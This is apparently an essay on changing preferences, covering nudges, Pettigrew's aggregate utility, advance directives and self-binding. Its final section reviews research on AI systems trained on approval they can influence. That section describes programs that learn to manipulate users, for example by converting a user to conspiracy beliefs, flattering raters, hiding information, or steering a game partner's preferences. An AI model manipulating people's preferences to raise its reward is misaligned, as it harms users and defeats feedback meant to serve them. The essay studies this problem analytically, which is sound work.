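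Sugden's more serious objection concerns people like Thomas. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sugden's reply to Sunstein. Thomas's view of what would make him better off depends on how somebody presents the options, so we can't use that view to decide how to present them. Sugden adds that Thomas's approval may not last. Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks shortly before the operation and wish he had refused.

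Thaler and Sunstein could answer that Thomas has *latent preferences*, the stable preferences he would reveal if fully informed and free of psychological errors. Sugden sees no psychological basis for assuming that people have them. Even well-informed people making no mistake may eat more salad when it is at the front of the cafeteria. Sugden also argues that a planner who relies on such preferences is plainly a paternalist. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never denied this and meant the test to constrain paternalism.

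Sugden is right that a single approving answer from Thomas shows very little. We could ask him again after presenting the same facts the other way round, and give his answer more weight if it stays the same. This would help with unstable judgements but not with Mary's, because she might prefer her plan for years, however it is described, and would have preferred the other one just as firmly had that been hers.

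Larger choices raise the same difficulty. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, developing an argument they first presented in 2019, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for some transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. If one government encouraged its citizens to have children and another encouraged them not to, both might later find most of them content. Paul and Sunstein think that a direct comparison of welfare might settle such cases, although they acknowledge serious doubts about whether anyone can compare such different lives. (Pettigrew instead applies to nudges his proposal for adding up what a person values at different times.)

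### Does later approval license manipulation?

A government that needs only later approval can get it by changing what people want, as the government in Pettigrew's adoption story did. Suppose a health ministry runs an unpopular insurance plan. It could improve the plan until 80 per cent of members are satisfied, or spend less on an advertising campaign that makes 80 per cent satisfied with the plan as it is. Both policies would score the same in a satisfaction survey, so a ministry that cared only about the survey would choose the campaign because it costs less.

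Sunstein raises this worry himself, asking whether a test that people's altered preferences can satisfy is a road to serfdom. He quotes the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero has come to love Big Brother. He answers that people's approval is still highly relevant to their subjective welfare. That may be true, but it gives no reason to reject Big Brother's methods. Answering the objection requires a separate limit on how governments may influence people, such as a ban on deception and threats.

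Requiring approval beforehand as well as afterwards would protect people from the ministry's campaign, and Luke, Edna and Ted would still get their nudges. But it would rule out some good nudges too. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who likes making phone calls while driving until vivid warnings convince him that it is too dangerous. He would not have approved of the warnings beforehand, but if he learned from them how often such drivers crash, his later judgement is better informed. If they only frightened him, he has less reason to trust it.

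Sunstein suggests looking at what informed people actively choose, which avoids part of this problem because no default has shaped their judgement. If 70 out of 100 employees choose the Gold plan after seeing each plan's costs and benefits, their employer has some reason to make it the default, even though Mary would be content with either plan. The reason is weaker if Mary's needs differ from theirs, or if the employer has spent years advertising the Gold plan to all of them.

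## Weighing earlier preferences against later ones

Nobody else can overrule Ana's decision to move abroad, but her own judgements conflict. She now prefers to stay, but once she had moved, she would prefer life abroad. Following the later judgement means acting against what she wants today, but if she always follows the earlier one, she will never become someone she doesn't already want to be.

### Present aims and timeless reasons

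Some philosophers think that only a person's present desires give her reasons. Yonatan Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* counts Bernard Williams, Harry Frankfurt and Sharon Street among them. Shemmer imagines a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock beside a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may spend the rest of his life disabled and cursing his younger self. On this view, the danger gives him a reason to be careful only if he cares about his future now. Most people do care about their futures, so the view rarely leads to such reckless advice. But Ana's later love of life abroad would count only to the extent that she now wants to please her later self.

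Thomas Nagel rejected this view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that reasons are timeless, so if a person will have a reason to do something, she already has a reason to prepare for it. Someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning now, even if she doesn't feel like it. Nagel thought that a person who denies this fails to see the present as one time among others in her life.

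The Italian lessons are an easy case because the learner's values don't change. Nagel also considered a man who now values risk and strong emotion but expects to value security and wealth in twenty years. If these values are like tastes, both sets give him reasons now, and he has to balance them. But Nagel allowed that the man might think his later values worthless and give them no weight. He would then be rejecting them because he thinks they are mistaken, not because they are in the future.

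David Sobel reaches a conclusion like Nagel's while still holding that reasons come from desires. He proposes that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she now has a reason to make it easier to get. This explains why everyone has a reason to prevent their own future agony, which Derek Parfit thought desire-based theories could not explain. Shemmer objects that a man who will one day care only about money need not start working for that future now if it doesn't attract him. Sobel replies that a person is the same person throughout her life, so her concerns at every time are hers. Shemmer answers that his birthday in ten years will also be his, but he has no reason to celebrate it today. He thinks future reasons sometimes have authority now, and that the degree of authority varies from person to person.

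### Parfit's poet and his Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit contrasts two theories of what people have most reason to do. On the *self-interest theory*, a person should make her life as a whole go as well as possible, regardless of when the benefits come. On the *present-aim theory*, she should do what best fulfils her present desires. More demanding versions count only the desires she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly, or exclude desires that are irrational in themselves.

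Parfit argues that the self-interest theory is awkwardly placed between morality and the present-aim theory. If Ana asks why she should make sacrifices for strangers, a self-interest theorist can agree that the strangers' interests are not hers. But she can also ask why she should give up what she wants now for something she will want only later. The theorist has to answer that it matters enormously who has a desire but not at all when she has it. A natural defence is that the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit. This works well for dental treatment, but it is less persuasive to Ana because she doesn't yet want what she would get in return.

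Past desires make the self-interest theorist's position even harder to defend. As a young man, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did later lose the desire. If all of a person's desires count equally, whenever she has them, he still had a reason to write poems long after he had stopped caring about it. Hardly anyone believes this. But if his old desire doesn't count because it is past, then timing matters after all. A self-interest theorist can avoid this problem by measuring how well a life goes by pleasure instead of fulfilled desires, and Richard Brandt used the oddity of counting past desires as an argument against desire-based theories.

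Parfit's Russian nobleman raises a different question about the past. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr, a young socialist, will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it, and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later, he has become conventional and asks her to cancel the document.

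Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. The person who received a promise can usually release the one who made it, but Parfit argues that the older Pyotr can't release Anna because he is, in a morally important sense, a different person from the one she made her promise to. For Parfit, what often matters is *connectedness*, meaning how many memories, beliefs, intentions and values two selves share, and this can weaken over a lifetime.

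But if the older Pyotr is a different person, it is no longer obvious why the younger one was entitled to give away the older one's land. Readers may also side with the young man because they approve of his cause. If a young reactionary made his wife promise to keep the land from the peasants and then became a socialist, many of the same readers would want her to break her promise.

### Pettigrew's aggregate utility solution

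In the 2018 manuscript of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew looks for a way to take both earlier and later values into account. He compares a person to a university, which lasts for decades while its members come and go. A person's members are her selves at different times, and her present self is like a chief executive who must decide for all of them and then hand over to a successor.

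Pettigrew first considers the suggestion that people's values never really change. Someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Monday and chocolate ice cream on Friday may value the pleasure of eating equally on both days and just get it from different foods. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once joked that he didn't want to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it, though by then he would enjoy it. Pettigrew accepts this analysis for food, but thinks it makes larger changes too easy to justify. If a person always values getting whatever she prefers at the time, she should accept any change of character that leaves her more satisfied. The suggestion also fits badly with the case of a novelist who longs to have finished a book but knows that she will stop caring once it is done. It is not irrational for her to write it, even though she never gets what she wants while she still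 wants it.

Another proposal, close to one of Ullmann-Margalit's, is to follow second-order preferences. On this view, if Ana wished she were someone who would love living abroad, she should go. Pettigrew objects that these preferences can change along with the others, as the reluctant father's apparently did. He also sees no reason to give them special authority. A man who enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Virginia Woolf could resolve the conflict either by changing his tastes or by giving up the snobbery behind his wish.

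Objectivists such as Ralph Wedgwood treat a person's values as estimates of what is really valuable. On this view, Ana's scores would change because her opinion about the two lives had changed. Pettigrew thinks it implausible that there is a single correct set of values to estimate, which is also a difficulty for Hedden's view.

His own *aggregate utility solution* is to choose the option a with the highest value of

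V(a) = Σ_s P(s given a) × Σ_i α_s,i × U_s,i(a).

Here s is a possible course of events, including how the person's values develop, and P is how likely she now thinks it is if she chooses a. U_s,i(a) is the score her self at time i would give to how things go in s. The weights α_s,i lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within each course of events. She takes a weighted average of her different selves' scores within each course of events, then averages the results across courses of events, weighting each by its probability.

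The formula includes the decision-maker's past, present and future values but only her present beliefs. Pettigrew argues that all her selves want true beliefs, and that her present beliefs should already take account of whatever she knows about her past and future ones. None of her other selves could fairly complain if she relied on her present beliefs, though they could if she counted only her present values.

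In Ana's example, she knows all the scores in advance, and we can ignore her past. If her later self has weight w, her present self has weight 1 − w, and her *aggregate utility* for each option is

- for staying, (1 − w) × 6 + w × 6 = 6;
- for moving, (1 − w) × 4 + w × 9 = 4 + 5w.

She should move if w is greater than 0.4. If she thinks she has only a 70 per cent chance of coming to love life abroad, and will otherwise keep scoring it 4, the value of moving falls to 4 + 3.5w. She should then move only if w, the weight given to her later selves, is greater than about 0.57.

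As in Bykvist's comparison, each later self scores only the life she would be leading, so the 2 that Ana would give to staying if she moved is left out of the sum. For this reason, Pettigrew rejects all reasoning from "I'll be glad I did it", including Harman's argument for working on her paper. Ana's gladness depends on comparing 9 with 2, but she should compare 4 + 5w with 6. He is right that gladness can't settle the choice by itself, but it can be evidence, as it was for the woman with the Monday report.

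Bykvist's theory in effect sets w at 1, so Ana's present reluctance would not affect what is good for her. Pettigrew would reply by asking what it means to value something if you would readily give up that value for one that is easier to satisfy.

The formula has the awkward feature that describing the same choice in more detail can reverse its advice. Pettigrew illustrates this with a decision to adopt a child called Sophie. He first supposes that at every stage of his life he would score adopting her 2 and not adopting her 1, so he should adopt. Then he describes the choice in more detail. Sophie may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and over ten years his guesses about which she is will change, as will how much he values having a child of either kind. With the probabilities and scores he chooses, and equal weights for three selves, adopting is now worth 0, so he should not adopt.

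Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of a person's past, present or possible future selves would care about. This removes the inconsistency in principle, but Ana would have to list the concerns of her possible future selves, including concerns she may be unable to imagine.

### Setting the weights

The formula does not determine w, and Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few limits on it. He shows that the obvious choice, weighting every self equally, can reward people for coming to accept injustice. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society can either fight for a modest improvement or train herself to approve of things as they are. If she fights, her past, present and future selves will all score the result 4. If she adapts, her past and present selves will score it 2, but her future self will score it 9. With equal weights, adapting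 averages (2 + 2 + 9) ÷ 3 ≈ 4.3, which is higher than the 4 for fighting.

Pettigrew therefore borrows an idea from Parfit and suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one. Selves may be connected by shared memories and beliefs, which usually become fewer over time, or by shared values. Only values that bear on the decision matter. If Ana's taste in music would change completely abroad, that need not reduce the weight of her later opinion about where to live. But her ranking of the two countries would reverse, so she has grounds for setting w fairly low.

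She also has to decide how many later selves to count. Suppose she treats each of the next forty years as a separate self and gives each a quarter of the weight of her present self. Together they have ten times her present weight, so w is 10/11, about 0.91, and she should move. If she treats her whole future as one self with a quarter of her present weight, w is 0.2 and she should stay. Pettigrew notes that people usually choose careers early in life, when their future selves greatly outnumber their past and present ones, but he offers no rule for dividing a life into selves.

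A person's earlier preferences can deserve weight because of sacrifices her past selves made. Blandine spent years practising music because she wanted to play in a band, and she gave up evenings with friends to study so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became fascinated by particle physics. Now friends invite her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics. Her past selves' studying helped her win the place, so Pettigrew thinks she owes them some consideration, much as a granddaughter might owe some to a grandmother who gave up pleasures to educate her.

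This gives the self-interest theorist a partial answer to the puzzle of the poet, since some past desires would count and others would not. But Pettigrew adds that an act done in order to be repaid is not a sacrifice, because he wants to stop people from using favours as moral blackmail. Blandine's earlier self therefore has a claim on her if she studied to be free to choose her career, but not if she studied only to become a musician, since that was an investment. The strange result is that the more single-mindedly she wanted to be a musician, the less that wish counts now.

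People can change their minds late in life without changing their values. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who, terrified on his deathbed, wants a priest. He also describes Brenda, an atheist who is converted by Michelangelo's *Pietà* shortly before she is fatally injured in a car crash. He thinks Bill still holds his old values and is tempted to act against them, whereas Brenda's values have changed and she may call for a priest. If he is right, Bill's case is like that of the diner with the second glass of wine, and we don't have to weigh one set of values against another.

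Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the freedom to set the weights limits how much the theory can help people decide. She discusses the book's example of Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself because he is more closely connected to his present self. Burri reverses the case with Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit her money to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better.

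Pettigrew could give more weight to morally better selves, and Burri agrees that his theory allows this. But a judgement about charity and portraits would then decide the case, and the formula would only reflect that judgement. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any decision theory could offer much more guidance.

### Do a person's selves share a scale?

In all of Ana's sums, we again assume that a point is worth the same to her before and after she moves. The table shows the results at w = 0.5 if we halve all her scores as an emigrant, or subtract two points from each.

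| Scores after moving | Value of moving | Value of staying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying 2, moving 9 | 6.5 | 6 | Move |
| Halved: staying 1, moving 4.5 | 4.25 | 6 | Stay |
| Two points lower: staying 0, moving 7 | 5.5 | 6 | Stay |

With the halved scores, moving is worth 4 + 0.5w, which is at most 4.5, so no weight would make it the better choice. The emigrant Ana prefers life abroad just as firmly in all three rows. If there is no fact about which row is correct, there is also no fact about what Ana should do. R. A. Briggs raised this problem for one person's different selves in 2015, and economists have long debated it for different people.

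Pettigrew rejects several ways of fixing a common scale. One is to set every self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 10. But a man could then raise his score for a lemon ice cream by imagining worse tortures, though he would enjoy it no more than before. Another method, from the economist John Harsanyi, requires Ana to imagine herself in each self's place and compare them, which relies most on her imagination where it is least reliable.

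Jacob Ross's method for comparing moral theories uses fixed points on which they agree. Ana's fixed point might be that she will enjoy chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much abroad as at home. Pettigrew objects that a complete outcome also includes where she lives, so her score for every complete outcome changes. At most, the difference that chocolate makes to her score stays the same. That fixes the size of a point on her scale, which rules out the second row of the table but not the third. The third row matters because the emigrant Ana exists only if she moves, so lowering her scores counts against moving without affecting the case for staying. If the same later self existed whatever she chose, as with Fernando, the change would affect both options equally.

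Pettigrew solves this by matching intervals. Ana might judge that her liking for life abroad would grow by as much as the difference she now sees between keeping her job, which she scores 8, and losing it, which she scores 3. Her score for moving would then rise by 5 points, from 4 to 9. If she judges that her liking for home would fall by as much as the difference between two outcomes she now scores 7 and 3, her score for staying would drop by 4 points, from 6 to 2. Two such judgements fix both the size of a point and the zero.

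This is a good answer to the claim that comparisons between selves are meaningless, because people do seem to make such judgements. But Ana may not make them accurately. She has to predict how much her feelings will grow, and projection bias would lead her to underestimate it. If that took two points off her later score for moving, she would stay.

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, questions how Pettigrew measures each self's scores. Pettigrew bases them on gambles, which assumes that a risk has no value apart from the outcomes it may lead to. But for a mountaineer, the danger is part of what makes a climb worthwhile, and a safe climb to the same summit would be a different experience. Randell argues that the same is true of some life choices. A new teacher who risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues may later be proud that she still cares about her pupils,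 and she could not have had that pride without the risk.

If Ana values the move partly because it might go wrong, a guaranteed success abroad is different from the move she is considering, and her attitude to gambles on it may give the wrong score. Pettigrew treats gambles as a measuring tool and concedes that they sometimes mislead. He could also look at how strongly Ana hopes for an outcome or how disappointed she would be to lose it. These signs are rougher, and Ana needs a fairly precise measurement because a difference of a couple of points changes the advice.

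### Binding a later self

A person can prevent a later self from acting on its wishes instead of weighing them. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), for people who value a benefit less the further away it is. Suppose a man gives enjoyment a weight of 1 this year, 0.6 next year and 0.5 the year after. His savings would buy 10 units of enjoyment next year or 15 the year after. Today he prefers to wait for the 15, because 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 is more than 0.6 × 10 = 6. A year later, if he weighs time in the same way, he will prefer to spend the money at once, because 10 is more than 0.6 × 15 = 9.

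If he doesn't foresee this, he will keep making plans and breaking them. If he does, Strotz thought he had two sensible strategies. He can *precommit*, for example by putting the money in an account that he can't open for two years. If he can't do that, he can follow a *consistent plan*, the best plan that he will actually carry out. He knows that money he leaves until next year will bring only 10 units, which are worth 6 to him today, so he would do better to spend it now on something worth 6.5, even though he would wait two years if he could trust himself. The conflict never arises if each year's delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36, he would prefer the 10 units whether he chose now or next year.

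Strotz's saver has the same tastes throughout and changes his mind only because the temptation gets closer. Fernando's problem is harder, because when he retires he will think he has good reasons to keep the money. Suppose he now scores giving 8 and keeping 4, and will later score them 3 and 9. If his later scores get weight w and his present ones get 1 − w, giving is worth 8 − 5w and keeping is worth 4 + 5w, so he should bind himself if w is less than 0.4. These figures don't show that the older Fernando is confused or weak, and if the younger Fernando binds him, the younger one's view prevails only because he acted first.

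### Dementia and advance directives

An *advance directive* is a person's instruction about her medical treatment for a time when she can no longer decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who proposed future-oriented consent) discusses such directives using the example of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed music, peanut-butter sandwiches and painting much the same picture every day. Dworkin supposes that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia, and he asks what doctors should do.

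Dworkin thinks that respect for Margo's autonomy requires doctors to follow her earlier refusal of life-saving treatment. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view still has authority. A competent patient who changes her mind is different, because she has replaced one considered judgement with another. Dworkin accepts that doctors might find it unforgivable to let a contented woman die, but thinks saving her would violate her autonomy.

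Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life as it comes and have no settled view of how their lives should go as a whole. People who sign directives may also know little about what dementia is like, and once they have it they can't reconsider. She thinks doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life and no longer remembers the values she would be dying for. Dresser also uses Parfit's idea of connectedness against Dworkin. If Margo has very little in common with the woman who signed, the directive begins to look like one person's decision about another's life.

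Dworkin's argument is strongest when a patient cared deeply about how her life would end and understood the disease, perhaps from nursing a parent through it. It is weaker when someone signed a standard form out of a general fear of dementia. Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) argues that many patients in the middle stages can still value things, such as being useful to others, even if they can't describe their lives as a whole. If so, patients keep some authority for longer than Dworkin allows.

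Patients disagree about how binding their advance directives should be. Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 people on dialysis whether they would want to continue it if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much freedom doctors and relatives should have to override that choice if doing so would be best for the patient. Thirty-nine per cent would allow no freedom, 31 per cent would allow complete freedom, and the rest were in between. These patients were only imagining dementia, but their answers suggest that patients should say in their directives how strictly to follow them, since a doctor who follows every directive to the letter would go against the wishes of many of the people who wrote them.

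### Self-binding in bipolar disorder

Some people with bipolar disorder want to bind themselves because of how they may act during mania. A person may spend her savings, take dangerous risks and insist that she has never felt better. In a *self-binding directive*, she asks clinicians to treat her in a future episode even if she refuses at the time.

Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK. Eighty-two per cent supported directives that would let clinicians override their later refusals when they were ill, 12 per cent rejected them, and the others were ambivalent. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Those who objected worried about practical difficulties and human rights, and some thought their judgement when ill was still valid. The respondents had chosen to take part, and most were judging the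 idea rather than a directive that clinicians had used. The support is still striking because it comes from people the directives would bind.

These directives are easier to defend than Margo's. Someone who recovers from mania can say whether she is glad that clinicians followed her instructions, and she can rewrite them before the next episode. Her judgements before and after an episode often agree, and she departs from them only temporarily, much like the diner. She also consents in advance, unlike Stone's patients. If she makes the same complaint about her treatment after each recovery, clinicians should stop treating the directive as her settled view.

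### When to keep options open

Ana could avoid choosing between binding her later self and deferring to her by keeping the option to return. She could let her flat instead of selling it and ask her employer to hold her job for a year. Suppose she counts only her later scores and thinks she is equally likely to end up scoring life abroad 9 or 2. A permanent move then averages 5.5, which is less than the 6 she would get by staying. If she could come home after a bad year to a life she would score 5, the average rises to (9 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7, and the move becomes worthwhile.

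The calculation works because Ana expects to learn something she can't find out beforehand, and trusts herself to act on it. Strotz's saver gains nothing from keeping his account open, since he already knows he will misuse the freedom. He is better off binding himself in advance, as is a patient who knows from past episodes what she will do when she is manic. Deferring to a later self makes most sense when that self will know more and still care about the same things, as with the shopper and her toothpaste.

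When a person expects her values to change and can't say whether the change will be for the better, she has good reason to keep her options open if she can do so without giving up much. Fernando could commit 5 per cent of his pension now and let his older self decide about the other 5 per cent. Pyotr could have allowed Anna to cancel the document if a friend who shared his ideals agreed that his older self had good reasons. Such compromises have drawbacks, since the peasants would have to wait for land they could otherwise count on. Some choices don't allow compromise. A couple can postpone having a child for a few years, but if they wait too long, they will have decided against it.

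## Training machines on approval that they can influence

A health ministry that wants satisfied members can improve its insurance plan or advertise the plan it has. A computer program that engineers train to win approval has similar options, but it may try millions of actions, and training makes it repeat whichever ones raise approval most. Because some of those actions raise approval by changing what people approve of rather than by serving them better, the program can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

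The usual method is *reinforcement learning*. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. For a program that recommends videos, the reward may be clicks. For a chatbot, it may be the ratings that people give its answers.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If engineers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice then eats badly and is sincerely content, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

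### A reward that can change

Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. They rely on a model called a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a new situation with some probability and earns a reward. The program's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues extend this model so that the program's actions can also change how the person assigns rewards. Their version has five parts:

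- the possible states s of the outside world;
- the possible states of mind θ of the person;
- the actions a that the program can take;
- the probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that an action will lead to a new state of the world s′ and a new state of mind θ′;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each state of mind, which gives the value that the person would put on a step if she were in that state of mind.

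A state of mind here includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so θ can change even when preferences don't. Carroll and colleagues chose this broader definition because current methods for learning what people value don't separate preferences from beliefs and moods. Such a method might infer from a weak chess player's moves that he wants to lose.

They call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Ana's choice is ambiguous because she would prefer whichever life she was leading. Engineers can still give the program a definite task by deciding whose judgement counts at each step. They can then use the model to work out what the program would do, but not to decide whose judgement should count.

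### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a program can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. He values the two actions as follows.

| Who is judging | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

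Bob now wants the program never to show him such material, even if he comes to believe it. If he did come to believe it, he would want the program always to show it to him, even if he later stopped believing it.

Suppose engineers add up the values that Bob gives to each step as it happens. He judges the first showing by his current preferences, so it scores −100. By the next step he is a believer, and each further showing scores +100. If the engineers instead count only his final judgement, he judges every step as a believer, including the one that converted him.

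| Number of steps | Doing nothing throughout | Showing throughout, judged as it happens | Showing throughout, judged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |

When judgements made along the way count, converting Bob is the better choice once there are three steps, because 100 is more than 30. When only the final judgement counts, one step is enough.

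The fact that the program produced the believer's approval may not be enough reason to disregard that approval. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news on her phone. A program that acts as her personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates it 100, and she wants the program to nudge her in future even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

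Many people would side with the energetic Diana, though others would say the program should respect her wish to rest. Any rule based only on the numbers has to treat Diana and Bob alike. To treat them differently, engineers would have to consider how each change comes about, perhaps using tests of legitimate change that philosophers have proposed.

Bob can't reliably protect himself by objecting more strongly either. If he scored the first showing −1,000, the program would need 13 steps instead of three to gain by converting him. But if the believer could adjust his scores too, the two would keep answering each other with more extreme scores. The model doesn't define an honest score, because Bob's two outlooks have no agreed scale.

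### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that engineers might give a program. The table shows what a program with each objective would do to Bob if he starts with his present outlook and at least three steps remain.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His at each step, as it happens | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
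| Final | His at the end, for every step | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | His at the start, for every step | Leaves him alone | Holds people to their starting outlook |
| Natural-shift | The one he would have had at each step without the program | Leaves him alone | Can't improve on how people would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | His at each step, but the program may not alter how his outlook develops | Leaves him alone | Forbids helpful influence too |
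| Myopic | His present one, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | That of one outlook chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Improvement for every judge | Those of all the outlooks he could reach | Leaves him alone | May permit only inaction |

The real-time objective resembles Bykvist's comparison of lives, because the person scores each step by the preferences she has at the time. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation programs that learn from clicks come close to using this objective. The objective shares the weakness that a stronger version of Bricker's pill revealed, since a program can raise a person's scores either by making her easier to please or by serving her better.

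Training a program to maximise total approval can even lead it to act against a preference that never changes. Suppose a person scores inaction 5 and interference 0 in one state of mind, and 25 and 20 in another that interference would put her in. She prefers inaction by five points in both. Over three steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, but interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the program will interfere. The higher scores could mean that she is better off only if the two sets of scores share a scale. Even then, interfering for that reason would overrule her on a question about which she never changes her mind.

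A program can also change what someone wants without telling her anything. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that plays a cooking game with a human partner. Every soup needs three onions but only one plate. The partner gets a small bonus whenever she does the job she prefers, and doing a job makes her like it more. If she starts out preferring to carry plates, the robot can raise the total reward by blocking the plates until she switches to onions. She comes to prefer onions and collects her bonus more often.

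The final objective comes closest to judging a plan by later approval. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual training of chatbots, in which people look back at finished answers and say which they prefer. A chatbot can win their preference by being helpful, but also by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the match is loose. The training also resembles the myopic objective, because people usually judge one answer at a time.

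Engineers follow something like the initial objective when they first learn what a user wants and then train a program on that fixed record. The program can then preserve the user's original preferences, even though this method seems to remove any incentive to change him. If a user, Charlie, has unhealthy habits of thought when the engineers consult him, a therapy chatbot may go on encouraging those habits when he would otherwise have begun to question them. If Bob was a believer at the start, the program would keep him one, and would convert him again if he lost his belief.

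The initial objective can also push people away from the preferences they started with. In an example that Carroll and colleagues base on Parfit's would-be poet, Derek longs to write poetry but would hate the life. Because his initial preferences set the reward, the program encourages him to become a poet and keeps him writing, though he then values each step at −10. The natural-shift objective has the same effect, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the program. Under the final objective, the program encourages him until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he regains his ambition in time to approve of all the poetry.

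A constraint against changing people's outlooks would protect both Derek and Bob. It would also stop a tutoring program from giving a bored pupil a love of chemistry that she would not have developed otherwise. The privileged objective allows such changes if engineers pick an outlook that favours them, so its results depend on their choice. Carroll and colleagues class Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged objective. It means roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

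### When only inaction is safe

The last objective in the table avoids choosing a single judge. Let EU_θ(π) be the total value that the person, in state of mind θ, would expect from policy π. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction)

for every state of mind θ that she could reach. Among the policies that pass, the program must pick one that no other passing policy improves on for some state of mind without being worse for another. Each state of mind compares only its own scores, so nobody has to decide whether a point is worth the same to all of them.

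The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the program encouraged, but would see staying undecided as the worst outcome both now and after choosing either path. The program may therefore encourage either career, though the rule gives it no reason to favour one.

The rule is less helpful to Ana. If inaction means that she stays at home, her present self can veto any encouragement to move, as she could under Rawls's principle. The tired Diana can likewise veto the nudge. Worse, the rule also counts the objections a person would have under any outlook the program could give her, even if she never comes to hold it. Suppose a health program could turn its users into believers in quack medicine. Those believers would object to sound medical advice, so the rule would forbid the program from giving it, even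 if the program never converted anyone.

Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction may be the only policy that passes, and suggest that engineers should then ask whether to build the program at all. But inaction can be hard to define when a program has to do something, as a news service has to show its readers something. In one of their examples, they treat ordinary news as the default but admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

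Their analysis also assumes that engineers know every outlook a person could reach and how each action would affect her. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They are right about the choice between objectives, which more data about Bob would not settle. But invented examples can only prove that each objective sometimes fails, not how often real programs would deal with people like Bob, or how many would deal only with people like Taylor.

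### Looking further ahead, or less far

The program gains by converting Bob only if it has three steps, so engineers might try to protect him by making it plan for two. The program's *planning horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards count. Shortening it prevents some kinds of influence. If changing a user's politics takes ten conversations, a program whose training covers only one conversation at a time can't try it. A short horizon also leaves the program fewer steps to regain the reward it loses by changing someone.

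Carroll and colleagues prove that, under the real-time objective, a program with a long enough horizon will change a person's state of mind if the long-run average reward per step it could earn afterward is higher than the best it could earn without the change. The proof covers cases with a finite number of situations, no chance events, and two states of mind, where the change from one to the other is permanent. The program loses reward once to cause the change, then gains from it at every later step. If it loses 1,000 points by changing someone and then earns one extra point per step, the gain outweighs the loss after 1,000 steps.

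But very short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets the next click but leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations, so a program that counts only the next click will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon could in turn reward getting users addicted, since the gains take time to appear, though Carroll and colleagues present this as a possibility, not something they observed.

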